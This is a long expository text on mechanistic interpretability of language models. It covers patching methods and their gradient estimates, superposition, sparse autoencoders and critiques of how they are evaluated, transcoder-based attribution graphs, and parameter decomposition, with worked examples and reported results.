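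A rank correlation measures how closely the two methods agree in their rankings of heads, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For indirect objects, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the prompt used three new names. In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.15 for indirect objects with new names and to 0.10 for a task in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one given in the prompt.

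Interactions are rare in the networks that researchers often use to check these methods. Of 129 programs compiled into transformers with Tracr, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr keeps variables separate, so their effects usually add up. A method that can't handle redundancy could therefore score perfectly on most of these programs and still fail on a trained model.

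### How the circuit depends on the experiment

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads are included in the circuit. Induction head 5.5 ranks second under noising when the corrupted prompt uses three new names, but none of the four induction heads would rank in the top 26 if the two names were swapped instead. This is probably because swapping the names leaves the repeated name in the same places, so the heads that detect the repeat do nearly the same thing in the original and corrupted prompts. These heads are equally active in both experiments, but comparing two prompts can't reveal a head whose activation is the same in each.

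The replacement value matters too. With average activations as replacements, the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead used activations from individual corrupted prompts and found a shortfall of 1.44. They also replaced each head outside the circuit at every position in the sentence, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the replacement value. They cite other work that found high variability across ablation methods, sets of prompts and subsamples of the data.

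"The circuit for indirect objects" is shorthand for the parts that distinguish one set of sentences from another, given a certain replacement and output measure. A claim about a circuit is unclear without these details.

### Estimating patches from gradients

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the backward search. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output, patches each incoming connection to find the ones that matter, and then does the same for the components they come from. Each test requires a run of the model, so searching neuron by neuron takes a lot of computation in a model with eight billion weights, which has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

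Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. If patching would change a component's activation from *a* to *a*′, the estimated effect is

Σᵢ (∂*Y*/∂*a*ᵢ)(*a*′ᵢ − *a*ᵢ).

This assumes that the output continues to change at its initial rate all the way from *a* to *a*′. Suppose *Y* = *a*² and patching moves *a* from 1 to 2. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series,

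½ Σᵢⱼ (*a*′ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)(∂²*Y*/∂*a*ᵢ∂*a*ⱼ)(*a*′ⱼ − *a*ⱼ),

which contributes the missing 1. The correction requires one more backward pass and doesn't require calculating all the second derivatives separately.

The corrected estimate can still fail if the function is flat where the patch begins. Suppose *Y* = *a*³ and *a* goes from 0 to 1. The true effect is 1, but the first and second derivatives at 0 are both zero, so the estimate is 0 with or without the correction. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the change into smaller steps and recalculate both derivatives at each one. In this example, two steps give 0.75 and five give 0.96.

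They compared the estimates with exact patching in models of up to nine billion weights. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
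| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well in the first two rows. For Pythia, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. For factual recall, even five steps barely help, so the estimates there are a poor substitute for exact patching.

Most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. An earlier idea was to correct for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, but the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost unrelated to it. Using the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent.

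A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be seriously wrong. Head 4.11, a previous-token head in GPT-2 small, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction was 1.32 times as large as the estimate, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend, and applying it moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89 per cent of the seriously wrong estimates, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had seriously wrong estimates. The threshold is therefore best used to decide which components to patch exactly.

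In all these comparisons, "error" means disagreement with activation patching. A perfect estimate of the noising effect would still rank redundant heads too low.

Scoring each component accurately is also a different goal from finding a faithful circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025 to compare methods of localisation, includes scores for circuit faithfulness. Zhang and Wang report that their correction improves those scores. They also tested GIM, a gradient method aimed at circuit faithfulness, and found that it estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. A good result on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other. As Zhang and Wang point out, their finding doesn't make GIM bad at its intended job.

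### From activations to weights

Patching an activation can show that an effect passes through a component, but the component may only relay what earlier weights produced. Suppose head H copies neuron N's activation to the end of the text. Before fine-tuning, N stays at 0 when the prompt contains a certain instruction. Fine-tuning changes N's weights so that the instruction raises its activation to 1, but leaves H's weights unchanged. Copying either component's activation from the tuned model into the original one produces the missing signal at the end of the text, so N and H look equally important. If we copy weights instead, N's produce the signal, but H's have no effect because they are the same in both models.

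Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use this idea to look for the weights behind instruction following. They take a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, copy one component's weights from the second into the first, and run the result on an unchanged input. Longer answers have no single right next word to score. They therefore measure how closely the model's internal state matches a direction found by comparing the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. If *F* is this similarity, a component's score is

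[*F*(base model with the component's tuned weights) − *F*(base model)] / [*F*(tuned model) − *F*(base model)].

For the instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Removing a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their activations into the base model restored little of it. The neurons found by weight patching restored more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons fed the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average, weight patching had identified about half of these neurons for the capital-letters instruction, and about a third across all six instructions they studied. This overlap supports their interpretation that early neurons produce the signal and the heads gather and route it, but it is limited enough that the signal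 may also have other sources.

Exact weight patching took about 20 days on three graphics cards to cover all the neurons of a model with 13 billion weights. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49 per cent of its top 1,000 neurons were also on the list from exact patching.

The method also needs two models with the same architecture, and it finds only weights that differ between them. If the base model already had most of the weights needed for writing in capitals, those weights would score zero. The direction used for scoring was reliable enough for only six of the instructions in the test set. Weight patching also places tuned parts into an untuned model one at a time, so, like denoising, it would give a score of zero to each of two changes that work only together, as with the inputs of an AND gate. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, removing a fairly small set of the early neurons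 could make the behaviour collapse even though no single neuron accounted for it, which suggests that this limitation could matter.

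## Finding features when single neurons mean many things

Ablation and patching both start from a list of parts, which so far have mostly been neurons and attention heads. Neurons can be awkward parts to study because a single neuron may respond to many things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Ablating it would disturb the model's processing of all four, and naming it after any one of them would misdescribe what it does. The prefrontal cells with mixed selectivity combined variables from one task, whereas the inputs that activate this neuron seem unrelated.

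Superposition is the usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to many things. A network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call these directions features. A neuron that lies partly along several features responds to all of them.

### Three features in two neurons

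Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to carry three features. It can use three directions, with 120 degrees between any two:

**f**₁ = (1, 0), **f**₂ = (−½, √3/2), **f**₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

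| Active features | Activation | Dot products | Readings after cutting off negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered exactly. When two are active, each is recovered as ½ instead of 1, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The first neuron's activation changes with each of the three features, so someone studying that neuron alone would find it hard to describe.

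Whether this arrangement is better than ignoring one feature depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only 0.03 per cent of inputs. The squared error, summed over the three readings, then averages about 0.00015. A layer that gave one neuron each to two features and ignored the third would average 0.01, 66 times as much. If each feature were active half the time, superposition would do slightly worse than ignoring the third feature (0.56 against 0.50). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on this kind of problem and found that they represented more features than they had dimensions once the features were sparse, meaning rarely active.

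The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Every pair in the three-feature example has a cosine of −½, but random directions in a larger layer are usually much closer to perpendicular. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions there typically have a cosine of about ±1/√2304, or ±0.02. Many more than 2,304 features can therefore share the space with little interference, as long as only a few are active at once.

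### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, each activation **h** is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and someone who wants to explain the network needs the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover it from many examples of **h**, without labels. Its encoder estimates how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those estimates:

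**z** = ReLU(E **h** + **a**)

**ĥ** = D **z** + **b**

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E and D are tables of weights, and **a** and **b** are constants that training also adjusts. Each column of D is one feature's direction **d**ⱼ, so the rebuilt activation is *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**. People often call the set of directions a dictionary.

With more directions than dimensions, there are usually endless ways to write the same activation as a sum. The SAE has to prefer sums with few terms, so training minimises the average of

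‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, and the rest is the sparsity loss. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them. The researcher also fixes every **d**ⱼ at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the sparsity loss by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. If a single feature is active with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's estimate is 0.9. The top-k variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. Instead, it keeps only the *k* largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some can use more features than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each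 feature.

For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on activations from Gemma 2 2B. Each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers, and the dictionaries had between 80 and 320 features active at a time.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

Training produces directions identified only by index numbers, so researchers still have to find out what each one represents. With tens of thousands of features, they usually use a language model for this. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o mini reads up to 15 passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate copy of the model then reads the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The interpretability score is the fraction of passages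 it classifies correctly, and chance performance is 0.5.

A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. As with a tuning curve or a probe, it does not show whether the network uses the feature. To test that by steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, **h**′ = **h** + *c***d**ⱼ, and lets the rest of the network run. If the feature stands for French, the text should become more French.

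Successful steering shows that pushing activations in this direction changes the output as the description predicts. It is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, since a large *c* can push the activation far outside its usual range. A stricter test, called RAVEL, also checks for side effects. The researcher takes a sentence about Paris, replaces some of the feature activations at "Paris" with those at "Tokyo", and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

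Early results looked promising. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were much easier to describe than the neurons, including features for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model claimed to be the bridge. The same year OpenAI trained a top-k dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

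### Does the dictionary list the network's own parts?

Feature splitting is one reason to doubt that the features of an SAE are the network's true components. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, so a feature for mathematical text might become separate features for algebra and geometry. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and so partly decides what counts as a single feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in 2025 that for this reason SAE features are not canonical units.

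The preference for short sums can also add features to the dictionary that the network doesn't have. In the three-feature example, **f**₁ + **f**₂ has length 1. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, a dictionary with a spare entry can list their sum as a fourth feature. Using that feature rebuilds the activation just as well and halves the sparsity penalty. A related fault is absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate in some cases because narrower features represent those cases instead. For example, a feature for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" if the "lion" feature's direction already includes the initial letter.

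Two runs of the same procedure can also give different dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in almost none. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had hardly any unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less well than top-k SAEs at similar sparsity.

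The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full dictionary. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, however, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched one in the full dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. In one loosely matched pair from another dictionary, the small-data feature seemed to represent medical topics and its counterpart mathematical expressions and code. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual features would survive further training.

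Other studies have tested whether SAE features are useful in practice, which they might be even if they aren't the true features. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every other method, and SAEs also did worse than other simple baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make better probes when labelled data are scarce, unbalanced, wrongly labelled or different from the test data, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. A team at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the raw activations worked better than probes on SAE features, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

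### Dictionaries with random parts

These results raise the question of what a high score on the standard tests meant. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing about text, yet their SAE features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They then used a trained transformer but made parts of the SAE random.

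Their artificial activations had 100 dimensions and came from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 places in its dictionary and a target of 20 active features, which is more help than anyone has with a real network. They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − mean **h**‖²),

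which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the mean. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although these three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features were active on one input in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent. They recovered almost only the most common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations, so a dictionary can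 explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the features.

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first has a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stay random. The second has a frozen encoder, so which inputs activate each feature is largely random. The third has a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If the standard tests detect learned features, the fully trained SAE should score much higher than all three.

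| BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 160 active features | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing column shows how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.5. Random directions may do well on probing because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. In the paper's main results, a partly random dictionary scores 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for a trained one, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

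But the probing and editing figures come from different restricted versions of the SAE. The frozen decoder does nearly as well as the trained SAE at probing but much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder shows the opposite pattern. "Match" is also a little strong, since the trained SAE was reliably better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across several layers, models and designs. Still, the differences were usually small, and smaller than one would expect if training is what finds the features.

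Some of the editing scores are less informative than they seem, because an edit that changes nothing would score about ½. It would preserve all the other facts while failing to alter the intended one. One frozen dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained dictionaries for that model scored only about 0.53, and those for a later layer of Gemma about 0.51. The similar scores in these cases may just mean that none of the dictionaries could edit anything. The layer in the table is a better test, since the trained SAE and the soft-frozen one both scored well above ½.

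But the soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and 0.6 is far above the 0.02 typical of random directions. The dictionary could have learned a good deal within those limits. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a true feature. The editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. Most of the editing score therefore remains when the directions can hardly move, which seems to me the most worrying result in the paper for anyone who validates features with editing scores. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs in general.

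### What defenders can reply

One reply is that the practical tests use SAEs for the wrong job. Detecting harmful requests and steering towards a named concept both start from a concept that somebody already has, whereas an SAE is meant for researchers who don't know what to look for. They can treat its features as hypotheses and check them by ablation or patching, so a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the dictionary lists the network's parts. The random baselines also remain a partial problem, because if partly random dictionaries give equally good descriptions, it is unclear how much training improves the hypotheses.

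The work on stability offers a more direct defence. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly initialised GPT-2, and the share of stable features collapsed, although the automated descriptions could still score well. Checking whether features reappear across runs therefore separates learned structure from noise where the interpretability score doesn't. The stability result also limits how widely the random-baseline result can apply. Korznikov and colleagues saw ordinary SAEs barely move from their random starting directions in the first tenth of training, and suspected that this was true of training as a whole. If two runs each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with independent random starts, and moved as far as that allowed towards the same true feature, their directions would have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well short of the 0.7 needed for a match. The stable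 half of the GPT-2 dictionary must have moved further than that, though the two papers used different models and dictionary sizes.

Stable features also matter more to the network's output. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the reconstruction harmed next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features mention fragments of words in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. A stable feature can still be wrong, since every run minimises the same loss. If listing **f**₁ + **f**₂ as a single feature lowers the loss, it could turn up in every dictionary.

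Even the unstable features of different runs lie in roughly the same part of the activation space, which is smaller than the part the stable features occupy. The main directions of that part in one run account for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for its own. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 features in general positions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well.

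On this view, the reliable unit is sometimes a group of features. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example, because the unstable features in GPT-2 still spread over roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. Korznikov and colleagues object that people label and steer features one at a time, so an SAE that is right only about groups would be poorly suited to its main use. When they let the probe use five features together, the trained SAEs still outperformed the best handicapped versions by only 3 to 8 per cent.

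Choosing features more carefully improves steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. When they used labelled data to choose the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) had already found that filtering features before steering raised the average score on three models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improves steering further by combining features with similar directions, as one would expect if the dictionary had split a concept between them. These results show that the dictionaries contain more usable directions than the first comparisons suggested. But selecting features with labels removes the SAE's main advantage over a probe, which is that it can be trained without them.

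Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many training runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE had far fewer unstable features and reconstructed activations about as well as a normally trained SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

The tests may be too imprecise to settle the matter. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the standard collection, SAEBench. Scores on two of them could get worse the longer an SAE trained, and he advises against using either. He also scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random choices made during scoring. On the usual one-feature probing test, which uses five datasets, two single scores have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is meaningful. The gap between 0.72 and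 0.69 in the random-baseline study is slightly smaller. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which makes the gap more informative, but the trained SAE's score still varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.026. A newer version of the test with 113 datasets can resolve differences of about 0.004, so running the frozen dictionaries through it would give a much better estimate of how much training improves a single feature.

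## Tracing how features and weights combine into circuits

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists features but doesn't show how one feature activates another. Suppose a language model is given the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and its features for Dallas, Texas and Austin all become active. The list of active features is the same whether the Texas feature activated the Austin feature or the Dallas feature activated both separately.

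The connections between features are hard to work out because layers of ordinary neurons lie between them. Each neuron combines many features and then applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by replacing the neurons with simpler parts, splitting the weights into pieces, and training networks with far fewer connections.

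### Replacing neurons with a transcoder

A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature reads along one direction, **e**, and writes along another, **d**. The strength of the connection from an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* is the dot product of **d**ₛ and **e**ₜ. For example, if **d**ₛ = (2, 1) and **e**ₜ = (1, −1), the strength is 1, so an activation of 3 in *s* adds 3 to the input of *t*.

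Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. If **x**ₖ is the residual stream entering the neurons of layer *k*, the features' activations and the predicted output are

**a**ₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ **x**ₖ)

**ŷ**ₖ = D₁ₖ **a**₁ + D₂ₖ **a**₂ + … + Dₖₖ **a**ₖ.

As with an SAE, training combines a reconstruction loss with a sparsity loss. Researchers at Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They then replaced the small model's neurons with transcoder features and ran it on test prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. The modified model's most likely next word matched the original's on 50 per cent of these prompts.

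A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain it reliably, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add the transcoder's error at each layer and position as a fixed extra input. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every earlier one, and the numbers the model uses to rescale the residual stream. The corrected version is constructed to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

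With these parts frozen, the direct effects on a feature simply add up:

input to *t* = Σ *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is its connection to *t*, including any route through the frozen attention heads. Each term becomes an arrow in an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the errors and the candidate output words.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the graph. The researchers convert the arrows into each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring signs, and multiply the shares along each path. If "Texas" gets 0.6 of its input from "Dallas", and "Austin" gets 0.5 of its input from "Texas", the path has a strength of 0.3. With the shares in a table A, the total over paths of every length is

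A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20 per cent, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They labelled each feature by looking at passages on which it was active, then manually grouped features with similar meanings.

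In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group both activate another group that promotes the word "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut that operates alongside these two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the group of features that promotes capitals, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened that group and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the group directly, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

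They then made a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California. Suppressing the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activating the "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento". This swap is better evidence than the suppression experiments because it produced a specific new answer, whereas many kinds of damage could have stopped the model from saying "Austin".

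The experiments are still coarse. The researchers changed whole groups of features at once, and suppressed them by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which goes further than removing them. They typically tried each change at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. The results therefore support the direction of the main arrows but not their exact sizes.

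### What the graphs leave out

In a representative graph for the small model, features supplied 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, and errors supplied the rest. Only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because an error at any step leaves a path incomplete. Errors can also dominate a graph. Claude refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

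Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". It probably attends to the earlier "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt", which is the kind of pattern induction heads detect. The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out this reason. Similarly, when Claude had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter beside 1945 but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct.

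The graphs also show only active features, but inactive ones can matter. Claude has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the can't-answer features would otherwise have been active. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

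Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those cases the explanation covers only a small part of what the model does.

### When the replacement takes a different route

A transcoder can predict a layer's output well and still compute it differently. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and to the original model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. Across pairs of features, one feature's influence on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it. The graphs are therefore useful for identifying which features affect each other, but much less reliable for estimating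 the size of an effect many layers away.

The training penalty on active features can lead cross-layer transcoders to skip steps in a computation. Suppose a network's first layer computes *p* from the input and its second computes *q* from *p*. A transcoder could represent this with two features, one for each step. But a cross-layer feature can write to several layers, so a single feature could read the input and write both *p* and *q*. This would reduce the penalty, but the circuit would lose the arrow from *p* to *q*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of failure in a toy network of logical operations, where the right circuit is known.

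For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a path through seven consecutive Copenhagen features, while a graph built from cross-layer transcoders reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but omits a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another over successive layers. A model may therefore be using intermediate steps even when its graph shows only a direct route.

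### Adding attention and removing the replacement

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain where the model attends. A head's score for two positions is the product of a query and a key, so if each position's activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally example, one pair could be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt".

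Analyzing pairs of features is difficult because there are so many. If a hundred features are active at each position, every head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. Several heads may also share one operation, in which case the pairs in any single head don't explain it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for the parts of query and key space that carry a particular property. It then calculates how much each part adds to the attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained.

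In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether a transcoder is necessary. They report that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as SAE features do, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. This removes the transcoder's errors, but researchers must again interpret neurons that may respond to several unrelated things. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* now lets other groups make and test graphs on their own models, provided those models already have transcoders.

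### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, so the parts it finds belong to the original network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

A piece **uv**ᵀ is a rank-one matrix that maps an activation **h** to **u** multiplied by the number **v**·**h**. It therefore reads one direction, **v**, and writes one direction, **u**, like a transcoder feature. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can match features in superposition.

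A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so the method looks for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces. A separate network learns to give each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. Training multiplies each piece by a number *m* between *g* and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be removed, weakened or kept.

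1. Run the original model and store its predictions.
2. Choose values of *m* at random and run the model with the altered pieces.
3. Do the same with values of *m* that an adversary has chosen, by following the gradient, to make the predictions as wrong as possible.
4. Adjust the pieces and the importance network so that both altered runs match the original predictions, while keeping the importances low and the remainder Δ small.

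The training loss also penalizes pieces that are important on many inputs. Without this penalty, a single piece could combine two unrelated operations, since their sum may still be a rank-one matrix.

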